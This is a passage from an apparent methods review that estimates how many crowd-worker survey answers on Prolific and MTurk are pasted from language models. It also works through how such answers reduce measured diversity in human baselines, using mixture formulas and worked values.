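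Correcting an estimate with error rates from other data can change it a great deal. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked four OpenAI models whether each answer in seven surveys was AI-generated. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, so flags there were presumably false. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the fewest false flags, but its false-positive rate ranged from 1.2% to 13.9% across those four surveys. It flagged 18.2% of the 198 answers to a 2024 survey on Prolific. The table shows how the correction changes that figure.

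| Assumed miss rate | Share with the lowest false-positive rate (1.2%) | Share with the highest (13.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 35% | 12% |

GPT-4 flagged an average of 42.3% of the answers in a 2021 survey but only 32.1% of those in a 2023 MTurk survey on energy, so the corrected share is negative, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 48.7% of the same 2023 answers. These answers averaged 14 words, compared with about 30 in the 2021 surveys, which may be one reason the error rates from 2021 do not carry over. The negative share makes the problem obvious here, but a smaller mismatch would produce a believable share that is still wrong.

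### The main estimates

The estimates below are in rough order of date. Some count answers and others count people.

| Study | Platform and date | Task | Sample | Instrument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, June 2023 | Summarise a medical abstract | 46 summaries by 44 workers | Text classifier | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Study 1 | Prolific, July 2023 | Summarise a medical abstract | 161 workers | Text classifier | 33–35% |
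| Zhang, Katoh and Pei | MTurk, July 2023 | Survey on energy | 1,166 answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 48.7% |
| Zhang, Katoh and Pei | Prolific, March 2024 | Survey on software | 198 answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 18.2% |
| Zhang, Katoh and Pei | MTurk, June 2024 | Survey on cybercrime | 520 answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 24.8% |
| Janet Xu and co-authors | Prolific, 2024 or earlier | Open-ended survey questions in general | About 800 people | Self-report of ever using a model | 34% |
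| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific, 2025 or earlier | Open-ended question | Pilot study | Any copying or pasting | 45% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, May–July 2025 | Three behavioural studies | 928 people | Keystroke log and hand check | About 9% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July–August 2025 | Five-minute opinion survey | 50 people | Paste log and self-report | 8% |
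| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, July–August 2025 | Five-minute opinion survey | 49 people | Paste log and self-report | 83.7% |

### The summarisation studies of 2023

The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from the 2023 MTurk study, in which Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers $1 for a summary of about 100 words. They received 48 summaries and dropped two duplicates. Their classifier gave 21 of the remaining 46 summaries, or 46%, a probability above 50% of coming from a language model. It gave 15 of them, or 33%, a probability above 98%. The difference between the two percentages comes from six summaries that scored between the thresholds.

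Sampling error is larger than that, with 95% intervals of 31–61% for the lower threshold and 20–45% for the higher one. Both estimates also come from raw counts, with no correction for the classifier's mistakes. As a check, the researchers looked at the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything, and the classifier flagged none of them at the higher threshold. This is weak evidence that false positives are rare, because zero out of five is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 45%.

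On 3 July 2023 a larger team ran the same task on Prolific, without any instruction about chatbots. The published article reports 161 workers, but its preprint reports 168. The team estimated the share of answers from language models with all three methods described above. Classify and count gave 33.3%, averaging calibrated probabilities gave 35.2%, and the corrected count gave 35.4%, with a 95% interval of 27.8–43.0%.

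All three methods use scores from the same classifier, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The correction also took its error rates from the classifier's training data, where classifiers tend to make fewer mistakes than on new text. A stricter test uses the 9% of summaries that the classifier flagged although their writers had copied nothing. If all of those flags were false, and the miss rate was 3.5%, about the highest in the classifier's validation runs, the corrected share would be about 28%. GPTZero's raw count for the same study was 28.5%. The preprint's figure of "around 30%" is a fair reading of the evidence.

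### Surveys and behavioural studies

A survey by Janet Xu, Simone Zhang and AJ Alvero produced a similar number, but it counted everyone who had ever used language models for open-ended questions. According to Velutharambath and colleagues, 34% of its Prolific participants reported doing so. Stanford's business school reports that about a quarter of participants sometimes used AI for help with writing, and fewer than 10% used it very frequently. Someone who used a language model once the year before is included in the 34%, but adds to the contamination share of a new baseline only if they do it again.

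The 45% from Rilla and colleagues is best read as a rough upper bound. In their introduction, they report "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", but their case study shows that the figure includes everyone who copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers were obviously model-written, but a single copy or paste is weak evidence of model use. The bound is only rough because the log would miss model-written answers that participants retyped. In the main study, which had several bot checks and blocked pasting, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

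The keystroke study gives the most precise figure for Prolific, about 9%. It had 928 participants, so sampling error is only about two percentage points in either direction. The researchers found this share even though they had tried to deter chatbot use. The preprint described these answers as AI-assisted, but the published version more accurately describes them as consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding".

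Xu and Malkin's two headline figures come from samples of about 50 people each. The 8% on Prolific was four people, with a 95% interval of roughly 2–19%. The 83.7% on MTurk was 41 of 49 people, with an interval of roughly 70–93%. In a ten-minute version of the survey, also on Prolific, one person out of another 50 was suspected of using a language model.

Leaving out the MTurk participants flagged only by their own admission would make little difference, because the paste rules alone flagged about 39 of the 49. More seriously, 40.8% of the MTurk participants had closely related IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. If a few operators ran many of those accounts, the sample contains fewer independent people than it appears, and the interval should be wider.

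### Estimates from 2026

Most estimates from 2026 do not count answers that people paste from a language model. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, for example, tested for AI agents. In person, 2.4% of people failed their tests. If people fail equally often online and the tests missed no agents, then agents made up about 4% of participants on Prolific and 40% of MTurk workers recruited through CloudResearch. Neither figure can be used as the share of answers that come from language models.

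*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* is another attempt to count agents. It also reports signs that people used language models to help with their answers, particularly on open-ended or difficult questions.

The share of workers who use language models can differ greatly from the share of answers that involve them. In the ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues collected, 68.4% of workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, yet their paper's title describes AI-assisted submissions as "rare and highly concentrated". Both can be true because active workers complete many studies. If 100 workers each take 100 studies, and 68 of them use a chatbot once, then 68% of workers have used a chatbot but only 0.68% of submissions involve one.

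Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) registered a larger trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, which is under way and due to run until the end of December 2026. They plan to measure AI use in three ways on the same people, using about 3,000 Prolific participants and comparison samples from other platforms. The registration contains no results.

### Prolific compared with Mechanical Turk

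A fair comparison of platforms needs the same task and the same instrument on both. Xu and Malkin used one survey and one set of admission rules, and suspected ten times as many participants on MTurk as on Prolific. The two agent studies also found the highest rates on MTurk. The three studies found gaps of different sizes, as expected given that they measured different things. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of online participants, AI agents and people in a laboratory, and also found high data quality on some platforms but not on others.

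The summarisation studies of 2023 showed no such gap. They used the same task and similar classifiers, about a month apart, and estimated 33–46% on MTurk and 33–35% on Prolific. Workers pasted text in 89% of summaries on MTurk and 53% on Prolific, but pasting is weak evidence of model use on this task. The sample of 46 summaries may have been too small to reveal a difference, or the two workforces may have diverged over the next two years. Either way, a recent baseline from MTurk needs its own evidence that people wrote the answers.

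### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates differ partly because the studies used different tasks. The summarisation studies chose medical abstracts because summarising them is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. The instructions asked for at least 100 words and warned that the researchers expected high quality and would check some summaries, which may have made a chatbot more tempting. In Xu and Malkin's survey, by contrast, the typical participant not suspected of using a language model answered one of the opinion questions in 12 words. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, also places text-rich tasks at the highest risk. Many diversity studies ask for stories or lists of ideas, which probably fall somewhere between a medical summary and a short opinion.

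The studies also differed in their deterrents to chatbot use. The keystroke study included some, while Study 1 of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* included none. Xu and Malkin's basic survey had no instruction to avoid AI, but its consent form stated that the page would record what participants typed and where they clicked. Some people who would have used AI may have taken that as a warning, so 8% could be too low for an ordinary survey without logging.

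The measurement method can affect the estimate as much as anything else. In Study 2 of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, one group of about 80 workers faced no requests to avoid chatbots and no obstacles to using them. Estimated chatbot use in that group was 27.6% by the classifier, 15.8% by the workers' own reports, and 10.9% by strict behavioural checks. A team using only the behavioural checks would have reported a figure close to the 8% and 9% from 2025.

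Estimates varied even more for the 198 Prolific answers that Zhang, Katoh and Pei studied. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 18.2% of them as model-written, and GPT-4 flagged 62.1%. The researchers also had models answer the survey questions in advance and looked for workers' answers with nearly the same meaning. With the strictest similarity threshold and the simplest prompt, this method flagged none.

The studies also count different things. Xu and Malkin count a person who pasted one answer out of three as a user, even though that person typed the other two. In a baseline with several prompts per person, the share of people who use language models can therefore be well above the share of answers that come from them.

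For an existing baseline with no logs, it is most sensible to start with the share found in the study closest in platform and task, then try a range of shares around it. Evidence from 2025 suggests that language models write about 10% of short survey answers on Prolific, though the true share could be higher or lower. For long, tedious writing tasks with no deterrents, the best available figure is about 30%, but it dates from 2023.

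### Why no time trend is visible

The Prolific and MTurk estimates do not show how workers' habits changed, because the task and the way of measuring chatbot use varied within each series. The Prolific estimates fell from a third in July 2023 to 18% in March 2024 and 8–9% in mid-2025, but the first came from a text classifier run on medical summaries and the last from a log of pastes in a task that asked for short opinions. The MTurk estimates went from 33–46% and 49% in mid-2023 to 25% in June 2024 and 84% in 2025.

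The closest thing to a repeated measurement covers only three weeks. Study 1 of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* and the unrestricted group in Study 2 used the same platform, task and classifier, though Study 2 paid slightly more. The classifier's average probability of language model use was 35.2% on 3 July 2023 and 27.6% on 23 July. The intervals overlap, so the difference is probably due to chance. A gap of the same size between two different years would be equally weak evidence of a change in use.

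Even an exact replication would be limited because detectors become outdated. If a classifier from 2023 misses more answers from later models, the measured share could fall while actual use rises. The review's statement that reported use in text-rich crowd work "approaches one third" does not resolve this uncertainty, because it summarises earlier studies rather than reporting a new measurement.

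GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1–14% of answers in Zhang, Katoh and Pei's surveys from 2021, and 18–49% in their surveys from 2023 and 2024. The surveys differ in topic, length and source, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But every later survey had a higher rate than every earlier one, as one would expect if workers began pasting answers once ChatGPT was available.

### What researchers have noticed

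In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 of the 100 researchers with experience of free-text crowdsourcing had noticed language model use in their data. This 44% is a share of researchers, so it doesn't tell us what share of answers came from language models. A researcher who spotted one pasted answer among thousands counts the same as one whose whole dataset was unusable.

The figure also depends on how carefully researchers checked. Only five of the 44 had used an automated detector, and many relied on their impression of the writing style. The other 56 may have had no model-written answers, or may never have checked for them. Among researchers with more than five years of experience, 60% had noticed model use. Velutharambath and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the others had missed it, though experienced researchers have probably also run more studies and so had more chances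 to notice it.

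## How much more alike pasted answers are than typed ones

How much pasted answers distort a human baseline depends on how common they are and how closely they resemble each other. Two teams have measured this resemblance in text that crowd workers submitted, one in summaries and the other in short opinions. Other researchers have compared human answers with answers they generated themselves with language models.

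### Summaries of the same abstract

In Study 2 of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 720 Prolific workers each summarised one of 16 medical abstracts. The researchers sorted the summaries with their e5 classifier and compared each one only with others of the same abstract in the same group. The average homogeneity score was 45.6% for summaries classified as model text (interval 43.2–48.2%) and 27.1% for the rest (26.8–27.4%).

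The score is Rouge-L, the word-sequence measure that Padmakumar and He used. It usually divides the length of the longest shared sequence by the average length of the two texts. One of the abstracts described a Danish study of autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. One worker might write "The study found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism in Danish children" and another might write "Researchers found no link between vaccination and autism among children in Denmark". These sentences share seven words in the same order (found, no, link, between, and, autism, children) and average 13 words, so the score is 7/13, or 54%. Whole summaries usually overlap less than two sentences about the same finding. For two summaries of 100 words, a score of 45.6% means a shared sequence of about 46 words, and 27.1% means about 27.

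Some overlap is unavoidable, because all English texts share words such as "the" and "of". *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports a Rouge-L score of 0.074, or 7.4%, for human-written summaries of different news articles. Most of the 27.1% therefore probably comes from having summarised the same abstract. (The formula in the medical study's appendix divides by the number of summaries instead of the number of pairs. That would give scores far above 100%, so it is presumably a misprint.)

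Workers who summarise by hand sometimes lift phrases from the abstract, which makes their summaries more alike. Among the Study 1 summaries whose writers had copied text, 29% of those classified as human shared at least a fifth of their wording with the abstract, compared with 9% of those classified as model text. Lifted phrases therefore can't explain why the model summaries were more alike. The model summaries did keep more of the abstract's key terms (40.1% against 31.2%), which may explain part of their similarity.

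A more serious problem is that the classifier sorted the summaries by their wording. It looks for text that reads like GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and texts that resemble the same examples tend to resemble each other. If it flags a typed summary for its chatbot-like style, or misses a pasted one for its unusual style, the measured gap grows. Random mistakes would shrink the gap, because they would mix the two groups. The researchers also sorted the summaries by workers' own reports and by strict behavioural checks, neither of which depends on style. They report "a similar effect", but the phrase follows a result about key terms and may not cover homogeneity.

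Requests and technical obstacles reduced chatbot use in some conditions, but had no significant effect on the homogeneity of the summaries classified as human. If many of those summaries had been pasted, the group should have become more varied as chatbot use fell. This is weak evidence that few were pasted, since a small change could have gone unnoticed.

### Short opinions

Xu and Malkin grouped participants by whether they pasted text or admitted using a chatbot, so an answer's wording had little effect on which group it was in. They compared answers to a question about how drone operators should handle the data they capture. The average cosine similarity was 0.535 among suspected chatbot users and 0.347 among the other participants. Subtracting these figures from one gives mean pairwise distances of 0.465 and 0.653, so the suspected users' answers were about 29% closer together.

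Xu and Malkin also measured word overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.125 among suspected users and 0.099 among the others. Suspected users' answers typically had 31 words, and two answers of that length would share about seven words at the group's average similarity. The others' answers typically had 12 words, and two of those would share about two at their group's average.

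This comparison is again weakened because the two groups came largely from different platforms. If a few operators ran many of the MTurk accounts, those answers could be similar even without a chatbot. A comparison within one platform would remove this problem, but only five suspected users were on Prolific, and only eight of the comparison group were on MTurk.

Neither flaw affects both studies. The summaries all came from Prolific, so a difference between platforms can't explain that gap. Xu and Malkin's rules mostly ignored how an answer was written. Pasted answers are therefore probably more alike than typed ones, but how much more is much less certain.

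### Breadth within one answer and diversity across people

In Xu and Malkin's study, answers from suspected language model users also covered more themes, with a median of four compared with one for everyone else. Two researchers coded the themes by hand. This is consistent with the similarity scores, because answers that each cover many themes can still be nearly the same as one another.

Suppose four people type their own answers about what should happen to drone footage. One wants it deleted, one wants faces blurred, one wants to be told about it, and one wants it kept from the police. Four others paste answers from a chatbot that tends to suggest deletion, blurring, encryption, limited access and consent, and each answer leaves out a different item. Any two pasted answers share three of their four themes, while the typed answers name one theme each and share none.

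In this example, the pasted answers cover five themes as a group and the typed ones cover only four. A small sample of pasted answers can therefore contain more distinct themes than a sample of typed ones, even when the typed answers have a higher mean pairwise distance. In a larger sample, people would probably keep adding themes after the chatbot had run out of new ones. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), a study of 2,200 college admissions essays, similarly found that each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4.

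Other studies have also found answers that are good individually but alike as a group. On the creative-uses test, Wenger and Kenett scored the models' individual answers as slightly more original than people's (0.711 against 0.696), but the models' answers varied much less as a group. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* describes a 2024 experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike. The explanation given was that the model had suggested similar ideas to different people. A researcher who reads pasted answers one at a time may consider them better than typed ones and not notice how alike they are.

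An embedding of a whole answer can hide this distinction, because it combines all the themes into one list of numbers. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) avoids this by splitting essays into key points and comparing those. People who had help from a single model produced more similar points than people who had none. Only 247 of the 419 recruits produced two usable essays, and the researchers suspected that some respondents were automated. Any that remained in the unaided group could have made the difference between the groups look smaller.

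Higher embedding distance does not necessarily mean more disagreement. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 29.6% of participants not suspected of using a chatbot asked for deletion, compared with 11.1% of suspected users. The unsuspected participants may have agreed on what they wanted but phrased it in many ways. Researchers studying diversity of opinion should therefore count themes as well as measure distance.

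### Comparisons with answers from before ChatGPT

Researchers who studied real workers could not be sure who had written each answer. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) compares text generated by language models with human answers from three studies done before ChatGPT's release, which removes the doubt about who wrote the human answers. The model text was more homogeneous and more positive, particularly when it described social groups in response to sensitive questions.

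Zulkey reports that the human answers tended to be more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanizing descriptions of Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. The models consistently used more neutral and abstract language. A pasted answer to a question about groups like these is therefore unlikely to express the hostile views that some people hold. Adding pasted answers would make the respondents look kinder as well as less varied, and Zhang, Xu and Alvero warn that it could hide real differences in people's attitudes. The effect may well be smaller for questions about forks or drones, which give people less reason to write something a chatbot would avoid.

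Generated answers may still differ from what workers submit, because workers choose their own chatbots and prompts and may edit the reply.

Pasted answers are probably not much more varied when workers use different chatbots. Wenger and Kenett compared models from different developers with five models from Meta's Llama family. The average distance between answers was 0.445 for the mixed group and 0.441 for the Llama models, a difference that was not statistically significant.

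Changing the prompt can make models' answers more varied. When Wenger and Kenett asked seven models for novel and bold answers and promised $200 for the highest score, the average distance between the models' answers to the creative-uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human score. Every model received the same instruction in each test, so workers who each write their own prompts might get more varied answers than the models gave in either case.

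Simulations also differ in how much human input they give the model. Wang and colleagues found that answers generated from the question alone were about twice as long as human ones. When a model only polished a person's answer, the length and content stayed much the same. A simulation that gives the model only the question can reasonably represent workers who do the same, but not those who supply an opinion first.

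Editing a model's draft can restore some variety. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people who wrote texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. For some texts, participants gave a model the details they wanted to include and then edited its draft to sound like themselves, and they wrote the others alone. The researchers used embeddings designed to capture style to compare texts by different people.

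The edited texts were 0.69 standard deviations less alike than the unedited drafts but 1.42 more alike than the texts people wrote alone, which suggests that editing closed roughly a third of the gap. A participant's edited text was closer in style to other people's edited texts than to that participant's own unaided writing. Participants had to spend at least two minutes editing and had chosen tasks where personal style mattered to them, so crowd workers in a hurry would probably change less. The study measured style and not ideas, and its participants supplied their own content, so it can't show how much variety editing would restore to a fully pasted opinion.

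### Whether length explains the gap

Longer texts can have more similar embeddings even when their content is no more alike. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With the embedding model BGE, the average similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, although the comments were the same throughout. With another model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no steady trend.

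Length could affect Xu and Malkin's result because the suspected answers were more than twice as long as the others. Their embedding model, MiniLM, was not one of Liu and Shu's three main models, so its sensitivity to length is uncertain. However, the similarity gap between Xu and Malkin's two groups was 0.188, larger than the 0.160 rise in BGE's similarity scores when comments became 15 times longer. Length alone could explain the gap only if it had a much stronger effect in their survey. That is possible, since everyone answered the same question and a longer answer has more room to repeat words such as "drone" and "data".

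Comparing answers of similar length would settle this. Liu and Shu sorted comments into five length bands, calculated the similarity within each band, and averaged the five results. Xu and Malkin's two median lengths, 12 and 31 words, would fall into different bands.

Several comparisons of people with models suggest that a gap in diversity would remain if answers were equally long. One of Wenger and Kenett's tests asked for exactly ten unrelated words, so every answer had the same length. The average distance was still lower for models (0.665) than for people (0.819). In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), simulated participants in website tests explained their choices in about 9 words on average, compared with about 13 for real participants. The simulated explanations were still less diverse (0.70 against 0.76).

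Word-overlap scores have a similar problem. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* warns that they are not meaningfully comparable when texts differ in length. One of its comparisons is between news summaries of similar length, with GPT-4's averaging 55 words and human ones 52. GPT-4's summaries overlapped more, scoring 0.098 on Rouge-L against 0.074 for the human ones. Each summary described a different article, so the extra overlap probably came from stock phrasing. In the study of medical abstracts, all workers had to write at least 100 words, which should have limited the difference in length between groups.

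### How the gap varies with the task

A summary leaves less room for variety than a creative task, because the abstract determines the facts, much of the vocabulary and often the order. Typed summaries are already fairly similar, which limits how much more alike pasted ones can be. The table compares the gap on other tasks. The association task asked for a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before.

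| Task | Source of the model answers | Distance between model answers | Distance between human answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on drone data (Xu and Malkin) | Suspected chatbot users | 0.465 | 0.653 | 29% |
| Creative uses for objects (Wenger and Kenett) | Seven models | 0.459 | 0.738 | 38% |
| Creative uses, one-word answers only (Wenger and Kenett) | Seven models | 0.708 | 0.850 | 17% |
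| Chain of word associations (Wenger and Kenett) | Seven models | 0.534 | 0.835 | 36% |
| Ten unrelated words (Wenger and Kenett) | Seven models | 0.665 | 0.819 | 19% |
| Reasons for choices on a website (*What Would GPT Click*) | Simulated participants | 0.70 | 0.76 | 8% |

The creative-uses test shows the largest reduction, which is consistent with open tasks giving people more room to differ. But the reduction shrinks by more than half when only one-word answers count, so answer format may matter as much as the openness of the task. The smallest reduction comes from questions about a particular website, which limit what people can sensibly say. Wenger and Kenett's human answers also came from Prolific, and if some were pasted, the true reductions on their tests are probably somewhat larger.

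Only the first row comes from text that crowd workers submitted as their own. Neither study of real workers used a creative task, so a researcher correcting a baseline of stories or inventions has to use a figure from generated answers or from a different kind of question. The researcher also needs to know how similar pasted answers are to typed ones, but both studies report only the similarity within each group.

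## Calculating how pasted answers change measured human diversity

A baseline's diversity score depends heavily on the distance between typed and pasted answers, because unless most of the answers are pasted, far more pairs combine a typed answer with a pasted one than combine two pasted ones. Neither study of real workers reports this distance.

### The mixture formula

If three of ten answers are pasted, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain two typed answers, 21 contain one typed and one pasted answer, and three contain two pasted answers. The group's mean pairwise distance is the average of the mean distances for these three kinds of pair, weighted by the number of pairs of each kind.

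In a large baseline the weights depend only on the contamination share, written *p* here (the detector formulas above call it *s*). If a researcher picks two answers at random, both are typed with probability (1−*p*)², both are pasted with probability *p*², and there is one of each with probability 2*p*(1−*p*). Let HH be the mean distance between two typed answers, HM the mean distance between a typed and a pasted answer, and MM the mean distance between two pasted answers. The formula below is this reference's own calculation and follows directly from the definition of mean pairwise distance:

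$$D = (1-p)^2\,HH + 2p(1-p)\,HM + p^2\,MM$$

Rearranging it separates the two ways in which pasted answers change the score:

$$D = HH + 2p(1-p)(HM - HH) - p^2(HH - MM)$$

The last term is the loss from pasted answers resembling each other. It is small when *p* is small, because *p* is squared. The middle term is the effect of the mixed pairs, which can be negative or positive.

The formula holds for any measure that averages over pairs of answers, including word overlap, as long as similarities replace distances for measures of similarity. It assumes that the workers who typed their answers are typical of everyone in the study. If the workers who pasted would have written unusually conventional answers, HH overstates the diversity of the whole group.

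### Worked values

On the creative-uses test, Wenger and Kenett measured distances of 0.738 for people and 0.459 for models, which can stand in for HH and MM. Each "answer" is a person's or model's whole list of uses for one object, embedded as a single text. Wenger and Kenett did not report HM, so the table uses three values: midway between HH and MM (0.599), equal to HH, and 0.05 above HH. The shares roughly match those in the 2025 keystroke study on Prolific, the 2023 summarisation study on Prolific, and the 2025 survey on MTurk.

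| Contamination share | HM = 0.599 (midway) | HM = 0.738 (equal to HH) | HM = 0.788 (above HH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.713 | 0.736 | 0.744 |
| 30% | 0.654 | 0.713 | 0.734 |
| 84% | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.555 |

If 9% of answers are pasted, the score barely changes unless HM is well below HH. At 30%, the loss is trivial or substantial depending on the value assumed for HM. At 84%, about 71% of the pairs contain two pasted answers, so the score is much closer to the models' 0.459 than to the people's 0.738 whatever HM is.

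Xu and Malkin measured distances among real workers that were closer together, at 0.653 between typed answers and 0.465 between suspected pasted ones. With those values, the score falls by at most 0.015 if 8% of answers are pasted. If 84% are pasted, it falls to about 0.52 when the distance between a typed and a pasted answer (HM) equals the distance between two typed answers (HH), and to about 0.50 when HM is midway between the two measured distances.

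Word overlap behaves in the same way. The Rouge-L homogeneity score was 27.1% for medical summaries classified as human and 45.6% for those classified as model text. Pasting 30% of the answers in a human baseline would raise its score to 28.8% if pairs of one typed and one pasted answer were as similar as typed pairs, and to about 33% if their similarity were midway between that of typed pairs and that of pasted pairs.

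### How far pasted answers are from typed ones

HM cannot be arbitrarily small. Ecologists call mean pairwise distance Rao's quadratic entropy, which *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes as the dissimilarity between two individuals chosen at random. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) points out that this quantity is twice the group's variance when it is computed from squared distances. Cosine distance qualifies because it is half the squared straight-line distance between two embeddings of length 1. The variance of two pooled groups is never less than the weighted average of their separate variances. *An extended Generalised Variance, with Applications* (2014) states Rao's general condition for a diversity measure to have this property.

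Pasted answers can therefore lower the score by at most *p* × (HH − MM), apart from sampling noise. The loss reaches this maximum when HM is midway between HH and MM, so the "midway" column of the table shows the worst case.

A more exact value of HM depends on where the two groups of answers lie. For a single prompt, average all the typed embeddings into one list of numbers and all the pasted embeddings into another, and let *c* be the cosine between the two averages. Then

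$$HM = 1 - c\,\sqrt{(1-HH)(1-MM)}$$

This works because the average cosine between two typed answers equals the squared length of the average typed embedding, and the same is true of pasted answers. Even when the two average embeddings point in the same direction (*c* = 1), HM is 0.624, slightly above the midpoint. A 30% share of pasted answers then lowers the score to 0.665 instead of 0.654. HM rises as *c* falls and exceeds HH once *c* drops below about 0.70.

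*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) gives some idea of what *c* might be. It compared the average answers of people and models on 846 analogies. For four open models, the cosine with the human average was between 0.78 and 0.82. Two random halves of the human answers had a cosine of only 0.898, so part of the models' shortfall from 1 is probably noise. With *c* at 0.80, HM would be 0.699, and a 30% share of pasted answers would lower the score from 0.738 to 0.696. Analogies are much more constrained than creative uses, so this value is only a rough guide.

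*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence, using embeddings of narrative components to find which of two candidate stories was closer to a reference story. Only 9.2–16.8% of model stories were closer to a human story than to another model's. Human stories matched other human stories in only 30.8% of cases, which suggests that a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. This would be expected if models write typical stories and human stories differ from them in different directions. HM would then lie between MM and HH, and pasted answers would lower the score.

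### When pasted answers raise the score

A mixture of typed and pasted answers can be more varied than either group alone. On Xu and Malkin's red-ball question, for example, typed answers tended towards "round" and suspected pasted ones towards "sphere". If ten people all typed "round", the baseline would have no diversity, but if three of them pasted "sphere" instead, it would have two different answers.

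The same thing happens with larger texts. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), a software tool for measuring diversity, scored 1,000 lines of news at 0.812 and 1,000 lines from scientific abstracts at 0.854. A 1,000-line mixture of the two scored 0.917. If the mixture was half news and half abstracts, the formula implies that a news line and an abstract line were 1.00 apart on average, much further than two lines of the same kind. Answers to one prompt share a topic, so typed and pasted answers should differ far less than news and scientific abstracts do.

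When HM exceeds HH, the score rises as long as

$$p < \frac{2(HM-HH)}{2(HM-HH)+(HH-MM)}$$

With HM at 0.788, the score falls below its clean value once the share of pasted answers passes a limit of about 26%. It peaks at 0.745, at half that share. A small share of pasted answers can therefore make people look slightly more varied than they are. Evidence from analogies and stories suggests that the score is more likely to fall, but none of this evidence comes from answers that crowd workers pasted.

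The choice of embedding model also matters. Su and colleagues compared 826 human essays with 826 model essays on the same questions. The human essays scored 0.825 and the model essays 0.824 with an embedding model that captures meaning, but 0.348 and 0.089 with one that captures style. By the formula, replacing some human essays with model essays could hardly lower the meaning score, but a 30% share of model essays could lower the style score to between 0.270 and 0.325 if HM lay between the midpoint and HH. The near-tie in meaning is weak evidence about answers to a single prompt, because each group had one essay per question and most of the distance probably came from differences between the questions.

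### Estimating the clean score

A researcher with an existing baseline has the opposite problem. The observed score is known, and the clean value HH is not. Solving the mixture formula for HH gives

$$HH = \frac{D - 2p(1-p)\,HM - p^2\,MM}{(1-p)^2}$$

Suppose the observed score is 0.738, MM is 0.459, and 30% of the answers are pasted. If HM equals HH, the clean score is about 0.766. If HM lies midway between HH and MM, it is about 0.858. That is unrealistically high, because under the formula with *c*, HM cannot be as low as the midpoint when HH and MM are so far apart. With *c* at its maximum of 1, the clean score is 0.827. If only 9% of the answers are pasted, the correction is small: the clean score is 0.740 with HM equal to HH, 0.766 with HM at the midpoint, and 0.760 with *c* at 1.

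At a share of 84%, the calculation gives clean scores of 1.41 and 2.20. Both are impossible because the mean cosine distance of a large group cannot exceed 1. Either the share is lower than 84%, the pasted answers vary more than 0.459, or both.

Narrowing the range requires better estimates of *p* and HM. At a share of 30%, mixed pairs make up 42% of all pairs and pasted pairs 9%, so an error of 0.05 in HM changes the calculated clean score by about 0.043, while the same error in MM changes it by about 0.009. Even if HM is known to equal HH, the interval for *p* in the 2023 summarisation study on Prolific, 27.8–43.0%, gives clean scores from 0.761 to 0.801.

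MM may have changed since Wenger and Kenett's study. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the creative-uses test to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Using the same embedding model as Wenger and Kenett, they found that the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. If MM were 0.40 and HM equaled HH, a 30% share of pasted answers would lower a clean score of 0.738 to 0.708 instead of 0.713. Uncertainty about HM matters more than this change in MM.

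If paste logs identify the pasted answers, a researcher can calculate HH, HM and MM directly. Without logs, the researcher can generate answers to the same prompt with the chatbots that workers probably used. The average distance between two generated answers estimates MM. The average distance between a baseline answer and a generated one, *X*, mixes HM and MM, because some of the baseline is pasted:

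$$X = (1-p)\,HM + p\,MM \quad\text{so}\quad HM = \frac{X - p\,MM}{1-p}$$

In the example with an observed score of 0.738 and a 30% share, an *X* of 0.66 gives an HM of 0.746 and a clean score of 0.782. If *X* is 0.70, HM is 0.803 and the clean score is 0.733, so the pasted answers have raised the observed score slightly. This approach replaces a guess about HM with a measurement, but it works only if the generated answers resemble what workers pasted. Repeating it with several models and prompts would show how much the result depends on that assumption.

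### The comparison with a model

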